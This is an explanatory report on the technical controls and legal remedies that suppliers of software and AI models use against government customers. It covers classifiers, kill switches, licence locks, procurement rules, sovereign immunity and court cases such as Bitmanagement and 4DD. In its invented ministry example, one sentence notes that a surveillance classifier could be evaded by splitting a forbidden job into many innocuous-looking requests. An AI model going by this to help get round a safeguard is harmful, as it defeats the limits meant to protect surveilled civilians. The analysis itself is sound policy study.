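# Technical controls and legal remedies when suppliers restrict governments' use of AI

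## What does it mean for a supplier to restrict a government's use of its product?

Companies that sell software, weapons or artificial intelligence often limit what the buyer may do with the product. A software licence may cover only fifty computers. A cloud company may forbid its customers to use its servers for surveillance of civilians. A government that buys or rents such a product, or an army or ministry acting for it, is a sovereign customer.

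A supplier can enforce a limit on use through a technical control or a legal remedy. A technical control is a limit that the product or service itself applies, such as a blocked request, an expired licence key or a closed account. A legal remedy is whatever a court, board or arbitrator can order after a breach of a contract or licence that contains the limit. Many suppliers use both. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal to supply AI models to the US military for classified work, with limits set by contract terms and by automated filters that OpenAI runs and updates.

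### Who imposes the limit

Three parties matter: the supplier, the supplier's government, and the customer government. In the OpenAI deal, the last two are the same, because the Pentagon is part of the government that can regulate OpenAI. When an American company sells to a foreign ministry, they are separate, and the ministry has to worry about decisions by both the company and the US government.

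In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft was enforcing its standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

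Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted access to two of them in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order of 12 June required it to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. It said that the apparent reason for the order, a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, did not justify recalling the product. A US official confirmed that the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department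 had lifted the restriction by 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

A customer loses access to a model whether the supplier or a government decided to cut it off, but its remedies depend on who decided. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) classifies SpaceX's limits on Ukraine's use of the Starlink satellite service as supplier-chosen, because SpaceX controlled the service and set the terms without any US order. When the supplier chose the restriction, the customer can bargain, invoke the contract or find another supplier. When a government ordered it, the contract gives the customer almost no protection, since a sanctions order overrides any promise the supplier made to keep the service running.

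Customers can't always tell which kind of restriction they face. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reports said that he had lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. According to Chavez, Microsoft corrected that testimony after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose the service altogether. Chavez wants the US government to name its legal authority whenever it orders a cut-off, so that nobody can present the order as the supplier's own enforcement.

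### What a supplier can build in

The oldest technical controls are locks and licence keys, which make a product run only for a set time, on a set machine or in a set way. *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) gives the example of Microsoft's Zune music player, on which a song beamed from one owner to another stopped playing after three plays or three days. The designers set this limit before the sale and did not have to act afterwards.

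A supplier can remotely disable a product the customer already has. *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, an overview of rules that the American Law Institute (a US law-reform body) proposed to courts, covers two forms of "automated disablement". The supplier either hides a "time bomb" in the code or connects to the customer's system over a network and shuts the program down. In public debate the usual name is "kill switch", meaning a way for a supplier or its government to remotely disable a product in use.

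When a program runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can cut off a customer by closing its account, without accessing the customer's systems. The overview excludes this from automated disablement, so the Institute's strict conditions on disabling software do not apply when a supplier blocks a customer from a hosted service. This matters for AI because many customers rent models through cloud-only deployment, in which they send requests to a model on servers that the supplier or its partner operates. A customer that holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without an account.

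Withholding support restricts use more slowly than a kill switch does. The supplier stops sending updates, data or spare parts, and the product gets worse over months without being switched off. This is a large part of what worries foreign buyers of the F-35 fighter. Chavez counts withholding updates as a kill switch too, and there is no sharp line between the two, but a customer whose product degrades slowly has time to look for a substitute.

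An AI supplier can also build refusals into the product. Developers train a model to decline some requests, and they can add a classifier, a separate program that scores requests or answers and blocks those that look forbidden.

A supplier that monitors use keeps or scans logs to detect when a customer has broken the terms, but monitoring alone doesn't prevent a breach. A 2010 commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, on Zittrain's chapter illustrates the difference with roads. A speed bump makes speeding hard, while a traffic-light camera makes it more likely that the police catch the driver. The same classifier can prevent or monitor, depending on whether the supplier sets it to block a request or only to report it.

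### What a supplier can do through the law

Damages are money awarded for a loss caused by a breach of contract. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Termination ends the contract and the supplier's duty to provide the service. The supplier can usually terminate without going to court, though a court may later find that it had no right to. Licence revocation withdraws a permission. When a software company revokes a licence, a customer that keeps running the software risks a copyright infringement claim. Governments also revoke licences. US export rules, as quoted by Chavez, let officials cancel an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice."

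A court can order a technical control as a legal remedy. Zittrain describes how the video-recorder company TiVo sued the satellite broadcaster EchoStar over patents and won about $90 million in damages and interest. The Texas court then ordered EchoStar to disable, within thirty days, the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes already in customers' homes. EchoStar could do this because its boxes regularly contacted the company for updates, though the order was on hold under a stay when Zittrain wrote. A supplier can also use a technical control before any court has considered the matter, as Microsoft did when it disabled services to enforce a contract term. Lawyers call this self-help.

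| Form | When it acts | Who judges the use |
|---|---|---|
| Lock or licence key | Before | The supplier, when it designs the product |
| Refusal or blocking classifier | Before, request by request | The supplier, through training and settings |
| Monitoring | During or after | Nobody yet; it gathers evidence |
| Remote disabling or closed account | After discovery; stops further use | The supplier's staff, or its government |
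| Withheld support | Over months or years | The supplier's staff, or its government |
| Termination or licence revocation | After discovery | The supplier or licensing agency first, perhaps a court later |
| Injunction | After a breach, sometimes before a threatened one | A judge |
| Damages | After, often by years | A court, board or arbitrator |

The earlier a limit takes effect, the less people know about a particular case when they decide it. Zittrain describes a service the US government once sponsored to help Iranians get round their government's internet censorship. The service blocked pornography by rejecting any site with "ass" in its domain name, which also cut off usembassy.state.gov, the State Department's own portal for its missions abroad. A court would not have made that mistake, but no court could have checked each page before it loaded.

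### An invented ministry

Suppose a defence ministry rents an AI model from a foreign company, which runs it on its own servers. The contract includes a usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses and bars the ministry from mass surveillance of its own country's citizens. An intelligence unit then uploads the phone records of every adult in a province and asks the model to rank those adults by how likely they are to join a protest.

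With a built-in limit, a classifier scores the request before the model answers. If it flags the request, the unit gets a refusal instead of a ranking. This happens without anyone reading the contract or proving a breach, because the company chose months earlier what the classifier should catch. The unit might still get its ranking by splitting the job into thousands of small requests that each look like routine data entry. The classifier might also stop an army doctor who uploads a whole garrison's health records to trace an outbreak, and the doctor could appeal only to the company.

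If only a contract term restricts the use, the model still produces the ranking. The company finds out later, if at all. When it objects, the ministry replies that the programme looks for terrorists and so is not mass surveillance, and the two sides disagree about what the term means. The company can terminate the contract or go to a court or arbitrator, who will hear both sides, but the unit already has its list. Damages would do little even if the company won, because they compensate the company for its own loss, which is close to nothing while the ministry pays its bills. They do not compensate the people on the list, who are not parties to the contract.

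Microsoft's case fell between the two. The *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* records that the Israeli ministry had accepted the same usage terms as any other customer. Microsoft promises not to read customers' content in such an inquiry, so the company and its outside law firm worked only from business records, such as the ministry's consumption of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources with information Microsoft could not reach. Before the matter closed, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Journalists found the breach, but Microsoft judged it and used a technical control to enforce its decision.

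It is unclear how much this achieved. An Associated Press story in SecurityWeek quoted an anonymous Israeli security official who said the cut-off did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official has reason to play down a loss. But Microsoft would not explain how it would keep the military from moving the work to its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft's summary cites reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor.

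### Why a government is not an ordinary customer

A promise to use a product only for lawful purposes limits a bank more than a government, because a government can change the law. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers to put an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts, which lets the government use the product for every purpose the law allows. This demand set off the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under such a clause the government is the first interpreter of what is lawful, and in the moment often the only one. OpenAI tried to address part of this problem by tying its contract to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, so that later changes in the law would not loosen the limits. Tillipman replies that outsiders can't tell how this would work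 without the contract's full text.

US government buyers also have contract powers that a bank lacks. They can end a contract for their own convenience and order changes to the work. Tillipman explains that under the ordinary procurement rules, a contractor who objects must usually keep working and claim money afterwards.

Sovereign immunity also prevents anyone from suing a state or seizing its property unless the state has consented or an exception applies. The Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) quotes a 1953 case that describes the US government as a defendant "only on terms to which it has consented." The company that rented its model to the invented ministry would have to get past immunity before any judge considered what "mass surveillance" means.

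Even when immunity does not bar a lawsuit, the need to protect secrets can prevent a court from deciding it. *General Dynamics* concerned a $4.8 billion contract for a Navy stealth aircraft, which the Navy cancelled in 1991 because the work was badly late. The contractors argued that the government had withheld what it knew about building stealth aircraft. Testing that defence would have exposed military secrets, so twenty years after the cancellation the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when they filed suit. The government did not recover the $1.35 billion it sought, and the contractors did not get the $1.2 billion a lower court had once awarded them. The Court expected the ruling to matter less in later cases than in this one, but a dispute over what an intelligence unit typed into a classified system could easily go undecided for the same reason.

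Finally, a government may be using the product to fight a war. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that US commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The invented ministry has no such power over a company abroad. If the company closes the account during an offensive, whether by choice or on its own government's orders, the ministry may have a good legal claim, but its army will be without the model while a court considers it.

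## What can a supplier win in court when a government breaks the terms?

A software company that thinks a US agency has broken its licence can sue only where Congress has consented to suits against the United States. For suppliers, Congress has mostly consented to claims for money, brought in a few courts under a set procedure. A company can win such a claim, but it will usually wait years and will almost never get an order that makes the agency stop.

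### The contract route

The Tucker Act of 1887 lets people with a contract claim against the United States seek money in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington. For ordinary purchases of goods and services, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 requires a supplier to take several steps before suing there.

The supplier first sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency. It has six years to do so, and for a claim above $100,000 it must certify that it is acting in good faith. The officer, who works for the agency, then decides whether the agency broke the terms. A supplier that disagrees with the decision has ninety days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. If the officer never answers, the supplier can treat the silence as a refusal. Appeals from the boards and the court go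 to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

The supplier has to keep working until its dispute with the government ends. The standard disputes clause, quoted in a rule-making notice on GovInfo, the US government's document site, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance". Suppliers have sometimes avoided this duty. In ordinary contract law, a serious breach by one side frees the other from performing, and some versions of the clause cover only disputes arising under the contract, which arguably leaves out a complaint that the government broke it. A supplier that stops work on this theory takes a large risk, because if a court later disagrees, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the supplier for the extra cost of a replacement.

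The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has closed that gap for commercial products, including software. Its contracts contain a paragraph that changes the supplier's standard licence. This was paragraph (w) in GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023). GSA (2026) moved it to paragraph (v) in July 2026, with almost the same words, and told its buyers to use the new text by 19 October. The supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract." If it believes the agency is in breach, it must use the Contract Disputes Act or another federal statute and continue performing.

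The same paragraph removes most other ways to enforce the terms. It bars binding arbitration unless agency guidance specifically authorises it, and it allows an injunction against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for one. A supplier cannot avoid these limits by writing a stronger licence, because GSA (2018) gave the paragraph precedence over the supplier's own terms. A company that wants a right to suspend service therefore has to negotiate it into the contract itself. The paragraph still allows limits that the company built in before the sale, because it protects only rights that the government received.

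### Copyright claims and section 1498

Many software companies have no contract with the agency because they sell through a reseller. Their main claim is for copyright infringement, which falls under a separate statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498. When the United States infringes a copyright, the owner's only remedy is a suit in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation."

Courts treat a government's unauthorised copying of software much like compulsory purchase. A government that takes land for a road must pay for it, but the owner can't stop the road. Against a private company, a copyright owner can ask for an injunction and, if the infringement was wilful, for as much as $150,000 per work without proving any loss. Neither remedy is available against the United States. The United States has consented to be sued for compensation for copyright infringement, but not for claims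 that officials broke a digital lock.

Suing the government's contractor instead doesn't help, because section 1498 also covers contractors who infringe with the government's authorisation or consent. The same rule applies to patents. *Full Federal Circuit Rejects Bid To Reconsider Martian Helicopter Patent* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the full Federal Circuit left in place a ruling that a NASA subcontractor was immune from patent claims over its work on a helicopter sent to Mars.

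A supplier's contract and copyright claims can both fail. In March 2026, a subcontractor on an Army veterinary records system lost its case because it had neither a valid contract claim nor sound copyright registrations, according to *Fed. Circ. Backs Military In Veterinary Software Dispute* (Moreno, 2026).

### The Navy and 429,000 computers

Bitmanagement, a small German company, made BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing three-dimensional scenes. The US Navy wanted it for SPIDERS 3D, a web platform on which engineers view virtual models of naval bases. As the Federal Circuit recounts in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), each user normally had to contact Bitmanagement for a licence key tied to one computer. This did not work on the Navy's secure network, so in 2006 the company gave up that technical control and supplied keys that worked on any machine.

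The Navy bought 119 licences over six years: one for $990, a hundred for $30,000 and eighteen for $5,490. Managing them computer by computer was a nuisance, so in 2011 the two sides agreed on a floating licence, which let the Navy install the program widely but limited how many people could use it at once. The Navy would now run the technical control itself, using Flexera, a tracking program it already owned. When someone opened BS Contact Geo, Flexera would check whether a licence was free and block the program if none was.

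In July 2013 the Navy began installing the program across its network, eventually on more than 429,000 computers. It had told Bitmanagement about the plan and received encouraging replies. Each copy contained a desktop program and a browser plugin, but Flexera, the tracking software, did not track or limit the plugin. The courts described a tracker that failed to work as intended and did not find that anyone at the Navy switched it off on purpose.

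Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 and lost the first trial in 2019, because the judge found that its friendly emails had given the Navy an implied licence to install the program everywhere. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that there was an implied licence but held that it depended on Flexera tracking use, since no sensible company would let a customer make unlimited free copies of its product without counting the users. Tracking was therefore a condition of the licence, and the Navy infringed the copyright by failing to meet it. If tracking had been only a promise, Bitmanagement would have had a contract claim but no copyright claim.

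After the case went back to the trial judge, the company asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, which comes to $85,913,400. The judge instead imagined the licence that the two sides would have negotiated in 2013 and priced that. The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) sets out the result, and Mondaq's *Lower Court Instructed to Look at Actual Usage* supplies the first step:

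- 635 people had used the program, and the Navy already held 38 licences, which left it 597 short.
- 597 licences at $200 each come to $119,400.
- A further 100 floating licences at $350 each, for the growth in use that both sides had hoped for, come to $35,000.
- The total is $154,400, or about 36 cents per computer.

The judge found that the Navy would have been the stronger bargainer in the imagined negotiation because Bitmanagement was in a weak position in 2013. Its revenue was falling by about half each year, it was selling only a few licences, and customers were looking at a free alternative. The judge was attracted to the argument that having the program ready on nearly half a million computers was a convenience worth paying for, but the company never estimated how much it was worth.

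Damages also depend on how the company had sold the program before. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, once made an infringer pay even for copies nobody used, because the licence set a fee for every copy. Bitmanagement had agreed to charge by simultaneous users, and the Federal Circuit saw no reason to calculate its damages differently. The trial judge suggested that he might have awarded more if an earlier ruling had not required him to base damages on use. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, almost eight and a half years after the company sued. The company's legal fees for two trials and two appeals almost certainly exceeded the $154,400 award.

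### A larger award, still in dispute

4DD Holdings had a better case. Its program, Tetra, combined medical records from separate military and veterans' databases. In 2013 the Defense Department licensed Tetra for 64 computer cores (processing units) and 50 users of a companion program, Studio. The written licence forbade copying, apart from one backup. Crowell's *Thank You for Trusting Us* explains that the government could not claim an implied permission, as the Navy had, because 4DD's reseller had authority to bind the company and had put the licence into the government's contract.

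4DD's program Tetra could detect copying, but the government did not use this feature because it posed a security risk on military networks. According to the Court of Federal Claims' *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2023), 4DD had to rely on the government's honesty. The company built an online portal where the government could record its installations, but the official responsible for the licence never looked at it. Nobody had told the lead contractor about the ban on copying, and it made thousands of copies while adapting the program.

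4DD noticed part of the excess in 2014 and asked for payment. While one official was negotiating, another ordered the deletion of all the copies at a government test centre. The two officials told 4DD they had verified a figure for that centre, but one of them had made it up. The government paid about $1.7 million in March 2015 for 168 extra cores. 4DD sued that August and learned of the deletions during the lawsuit. The court imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions on the government for destroying evidence.

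The court found that use exceeded the licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 Studio users. At the $10,447 per core that the government had paid, the extra cores alone would have cost about $3.03 billion, and 4DD sought more than $5 billion in all. The judge again based damages on a hypothetical negotiation and awarded $12,683,065.86. He refused to price Studio per user because the contractor had only about sixty people working on the project, so most of the licences would have had no user.

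In July 2026 the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) approved the method but threw out the award. The judge had weakened 4DD's bargaining position in the imagined negotiation by assuming everyone knew the Pentagon would later abandon Tetra, which nobody could have foreseen in 2013. That error may have made the award too small. He had also set the Studio payment at $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement, but the government does not owe that kind of damages. The court sent the case back for a new calculation, which could raise the total, lower it or leave it unchanged. According to Mealey's' *Software Makers* (2026), 4DD then asked the Federal Circuit to reconsider, arguing that real licences between the parties had already set the price.

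| | Bitmanagement | 4DD |
|---|---|---|
| Control on copying or use | Tracker run by the Navy; did not cover the plugin | Built-in detection left off for security |
| Excess the court found | 597 users, plus 100 floating licences | 290,334 cores and 171,421 users |
| Sought | $85.9 million | More than $5 billion |
| Awarded | $154,400 | $12.7 million, since vacated in part |
| Time in court | 2016 to 2025 | 2015 onwards |

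In both cases the supplier gave up its technical control because a military network would not accept it. Years later, it had to use the customer's incomplete records to prove how far the customer had exceeded the terms.

### When the evidence is secret

In *General Dynamics*, the dispute over the cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court had to decide what happens when judges cannot read the records, as they could in the previous two cases.

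Usually, if the government shows that a piece of evidence would reveal a military secret, the court excludes it and the case goes on without it. In a few cases the contract itself is secret. In the 1870s the Court refused to hear a claim for the pay of a man said to have spied for President Lincoln, because a trial would have exposed the arrangement. *General Dynamics* fell in between, because the contract's existence was public but the contractors' defence was secret. The Court thought it unfair to let the government win merely because the contractors could not present that defence, but it would not assume the defence was true either. It left each side with the money it already had, reasoning that both had accepted this risk when they signed a contract involving so many secrets.

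That rule favours whichever side already has what it wants when the suit begins. In a dispute over a classified use of an AI model, a government that is still using the model would go on using it. A supplier that had already closed the account would not have to reopen it, unless a contract term or another law required that. The GSA paragraph forbids suppliers to suspend service on their own, so if a supplier bound by it sued and the case reached a stalemate, the government would normally keep using the model.

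### Suing a foreign state

An American supplier with a complaint against a foreign ministry can try suing in the ministry's home courts or in American ones. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from suit in American courts unless an exception applies. The most useful exception for suppliers covers commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that whether an act is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. A state that buys bullets is acting commercially because private companies also sign contracts to buy goods. By the same reasoning, a ministry that rents an AI model is acting commercially even if it wants the model for spying.

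The lawsuit must be about the commercial act. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), an American said that Saudi police had tortured him after he reported safety problems at the hospital that employed him. The US Supreme Court held that his claim was about police conduct, a sovereign matter, even though a job contract had brought him to the country. A supplier would want to present its case as a breach of a software contract, but the ministry would answer that the supplier was really objecting to how a state polices its citizens.

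The exception also requires a link to the United States, such as a direct effect there. In *Weltover*, the missed payments were due in New York, which was enough. A ministry that pays on time but misuses a model in its own country may not cause a comparable effect, although the supplier's argument would be stronger if the model ran on American servers.

A supplier can avoid most arguments over immunity by having the state waive it in the contract or by including an arbitration clause. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, a state that has agreed to arbitrate cannot use immunity to block a suit to enforce the agreement or confirm an award. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to recognise foreign arbitral awards, with limited exceptions. Arbitration works best for recovering unpaid bills. An arbitrator might order a ministry to end a surveillance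 programme, but a court abroad has no practical way to make the ministry obey.

A supplier that wins in court may still be unable to collect, because a state that has lost its immunity from suit may still have immunity from seizure. In the United States, a winner can generally seize a foreign state's property only if it is in the country and in commercial use, and federal law specially protects military property and central bank funds. In 2012 the hedge fund NML Capital, which held unpaid Argentine bonds, persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release about two months later. NML had more success with an American injunction that stopped Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it paid NML too, and Argentina settled in 2016. Argentina needed access to American banks, but a ministry that already has the product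 it wants may not need anything comparable from the supplier's country.

### Do these remedies deter anyone?

Governments often pay. In the United States, a standing fund covers most court judgments against the government, so a winning supplier does not have to wait for Congress to approve the money. An agency that loses under the Contract Disputes Act must repay the fund from its own budget. In 2013 the government paid the software company Apptricity $50 million to settle a claim that the Army had installed the company's logistics program on thousands of devices without licences. 4DD received its first $1.7 million without a lawsuit, about seven months after it approached the government.

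Audits also help. The GSA paragraph lets a supplier keep a right to audit the agency at the supplier's expense and to bill for what it finds, though the agency owes nothing on a disputed bill until the dispute is resolved. In the Tetra case, the court sanctioned the government over destroyed evidence and published an opinion describing officials who tried to hide infringement. Future suppliers can read that opinion before they set their prices, which gives other agencies some reason to keep better records.

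The same case shows where deterrence fails. The contract's chief engineer did not know that the licence banned copying, because he had only skimmed that part. His colleague worried from the start that the government would lose track of its copies and asked for the portal, but never checked it. Neither told the contractor about the limits. When 4DD asked for the list price, the contracting officer answered that 4DD could "fight it out in court." She had little reason to worry, since a court was unlikely to charge the government much more than a fair price for what it had used. 4DD said it waited months before complaining because it wanted to support the project.

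Damages probably deter best when breaches are easy to count and the officials who commit them know the rule. Unlicensed copies can be easy to count. Violations of a ban on using a model for mass surveillance are harder to count, and the analysts who type the requests may never have seen the contract.

### A breach that costs the supplier nothing

Software suppliers usually sue over unpaid licence fees. But an AI company whose paying customer breaks a contract's ban on surveillance has lost almost no money, so it might win only a token sum for breach of contract.

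Copyright law is unlikely to give the supplier another remedy. A ban on using a model for a particular purpose does not limit copying, and a customer that uses the model on the supplier's servers may never copy it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about the online game World of Warcraft, the Ninth Circuit held that players who broke a ban on automated play had breached a contract but had not infringed copyright, because the ban did not concern the rights that copyright protects.

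Even if the company could prove infringement, for example by a ministry that held the model weights, the method in *Bitmanagement* would work against it. The law firm Wiley's *COFC Releases Decision on Damages Owed by DOD in Copyright Infringement Case* notes that the copying of Tetra had not lost 4DD any sales or reduced the value of its copyright, which is why the court priced a hypothetical licence. For a forbidden use, the court would have to estimate what the company would have charged for permission, when the company would have refused at any price. Because section 1498 works as a compulsory licence, the court would look for a price anyway, and it might settle on the ordinary rental fee that the government had already paid. The statute does guarantee minimum damages, which are $750 by the figures the Federal Circuit quotes.

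The company could try to write a fixed penalty for misuse into the contract. This may work with a foreign ministry if the sum is a reasonable forecast of harm and the parties have agreed to arbitrate. It probably won't work with an American agency, because the GSA terms strike out any promise to pay future penalties that would break the Anti-Deficiency Act, which stops officials from committing money that Congress has not provided.

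A supplier can still get a ruling on what the term means. Under the Contract Disputes Act, it can ask the contracting officer to interpret the contract. If it disagrees with the answer, it can take the question to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims without claiming any money. This remedy best suits disputes over whether a programme counts as mass surveillance. It works only if the supplier learns about the programme, the evidence isn't secret, and the agency chooses to follow a ruling that doesn't order it to stop.

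A supplier can also decline to sell again when the contract ends, which requires no proof of loss. It should first check whether it has granted option years, which let the agency extend the contract on the old terms without the supplier's consent. 4DD's licence contained several option years.

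## What happens when suppliers lock software or switch it off remotely?

A lock built into a product stops it automatically when the customer breaches the supplier's terms, so the supplier does not have to notice the breach, prove it or show a loss. Most business software has a lock of some kind. Such locks are known as digital rights management (DRM), a term for any technology that makes a copy of a program, film or book work only on the supplier's conditions.

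A common design for business software works like this:

1. The supplier encrypts (scrambles) the program, or an essential part of it, so that the file is useless without a digital key.
2. The customer installs the program and enters a licence key. The program sends this to the supplier's licence server, along with a fingerprint of the machine, worked out from details such as its disk's serial number. If the customer has licences left, the server returns a licence file that unlocks the program until a stated date. The supplier signs the file cryptographically, so the customer cannot forge one.
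3. Every few days or weeks, the program contacts the server for a fresh licence file.
4. If no fresh file arrives, the program usually runs for a grace period and then stops, or lets the customer read old work but not add to it.

A licence key that requires periodic check-ins works as a kill switch, since the supplier can cut off a customer by refusing to renew it. The time between renewals determines how quickly the cutoff takes effect. If the program renews every thirty days, a customer that renewed yesterday has another month. Secure military networks often have no connection to the supplier. In that case, the supplier has to issue a licence file that lasts for the whole term, and it can't withdraw the file.

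The customer also holds the code that enforces the lock. The program must decrypt itself in the computer's memory to run, and the instruction that compares today's date with the expiry date is on the customer's disk. A skilled programmer can find and change that instruction, so this kind of lock is more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it. Software that runs on the supplier's servers doesn't have this weakness, because the customer has no copy to alter.

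### The law against breaking locks

American law forbids people to break these locks. Section 1201 of the copyright code, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. Bypassing includes decrypting the work, or removing or deactivating the measure, without the owner's authority. The section also bans trade in tools made for bypassing such measures.

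Section 1201 can help a supplier that objects to how a customer uses a product, even if the customer has copied nothing. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit found that World of Warcraft players who broke the game's ban on automated play had not infringed copyright. It still held the seller of the automation program liable under the section, because the program evaded software that Blizzard used to keep automated players out. The Federal Circuit reads the section more narrowly. In a 2004 case about garage-door openers, it required a link between breaking the lock and infringing copyright.

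Section 1201 exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, information security, or intelligence activity" by federal, state and local officials, and by contractors working for them. Information security means finding and fixing weaknesses in government computers. An intelligence agency may therefore break the lock on a program it is investigating, but an army office that wants to keep using a logistics program after the licence expires would have trouble qualifying for the exemption. The exemption does not cover foreign governments, though American copyright law generally does not apply to what a ministry does in its own country.

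An American agency outside the exemption still has little to fear, because of a dispute over a program that a sergeant wrote in his spare time. The Federal Circuit's *Blueport Company v. US* (2008) recounts that Mark Davenport taught himself programming after the Air Force refused to train him, then wrote a program at home for handling its staffing data. He gave it to colleagues and set each version to expire so that they would download the next one. The Air Force came to feel that it depended on him too much and asked for the source code, the human-readable text that programmers work from. When he refused, his superiors threatened him with a demotion and a pay cut. He transferred his rights to a company called Blueport, which offered the Air Force a licence. The Air Force declined and hired a contractor, SAIC, whose programmers altered the program itself to push back the expiry date.

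Blueport sued in 2002 for copyright infringement and for breaking the lock. The copyright claim failed because section 1498, the statute that allows such claims against the United States, excludes government employees who were in a position to influence the government's use of their work. The lock claim failed because Congress must waive sovereign immunity expressly, and section 1201 contains no such waiver. That section restricts what a "person" may do, a term that does not include the government, so the same bar applies to every supplier.

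An outside company in Blueport's place would still have a copyright claim if the agency made copies beyond its licence. It would probably recover the same fair price whether or not the agency had broken a lock to make them. The court did not decide whether a supplier could sue the contractor that did the work.

### Revlon's warehouses

An expiry date that the customer agreed to causes little legal trouble. Courts and lawmakers have been much warier of a supplier that shuts down a customer's system during a dispute.

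A 1990 dispute over an inventory program made this a public issue. According to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990), Logisticon, a small company, wrote the program for the cosmetics maker Revlon under a $1.2 million contract. Revlon said the program never worked properly, and on 9 October it gave notice that it wanted to cancel and would withhold further payments. In the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. Two national distribution centres shut down, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. Logisticon's president wrote to Revlon that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available." Logisticon restored the software on 19 October, and Revlon sued within days.

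The shutdown delayed deliveries worth $20 million, according to Gitter's *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (1993). That was more than a hundred times the unpaid sum of $180,000 reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Revlon Settles Suit With Software House* (1991). Revlon and Logisticon settled on undisclosed terms, and no court ruled on whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

Logisticon called its action a repossession, and American commercial law lets a lender take back a car from a defaulting buyer without going to court. The main safeguard is that the lender must not breach the peace, meaning it must not use or threaten violence. Gitter points out that this safeguard doesn't protect a customer whose supplier disables software over a phone line, because the two sides never meet. The customer's losses can also be far larger than the debt, and the old rules gave a defaulting customer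 no compensation for lost business.

Other courts of the time looked mainly at whether the customer had agreed to the remedy. A federal court in Minnesota allowed a supplier to deactivate leased software because the contract authorised it. An Oklahoma court barred a supplier from using a shut-off device that it had not disclosed. A Missouri court awarded punitive damages against a programmer who had locked a client's system to enforce a contract.

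The drafters of the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (UCITA), a model law for American states to adopt, tried to write down when a supplier may disable a customer's software by electronic means. Section 816 sets these conditions:

- The customer must agree to the remedy separately. Accepting a licence that happens to mention it is not enough.
- The supplier must give a named person at the customer fifteen days' written notice, describing the breach.
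- The supplier may not go ahead if it has reason to know that the shutdown will cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects outsiders.
- The customer can ask a court for a prompt hearing, and cannot sign these protections away in advance.

A supplier that breaks the rules owes damages, which can include the customer's lost business even if the licence excludes such losses, for instance when the supplier gave no notice. Logisticon would have broken almost all of these rules, since its fax reached Revlon after the software had stopped.

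Fifteen days is not long to hire a lawyer and get an injunction, and ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, warned that in some parts of the country it might be impossible. Virginia lengthened the period to forty-five days when it adopted the model law (Code of Virginia, *Limitations on electronic self-help*). The *Report of Subcommittee on Clarity* (2002) from NCCUSL, the conference of state commissioners that wrote the model law, later set out an amendment that would ban electronic self-help altogether.

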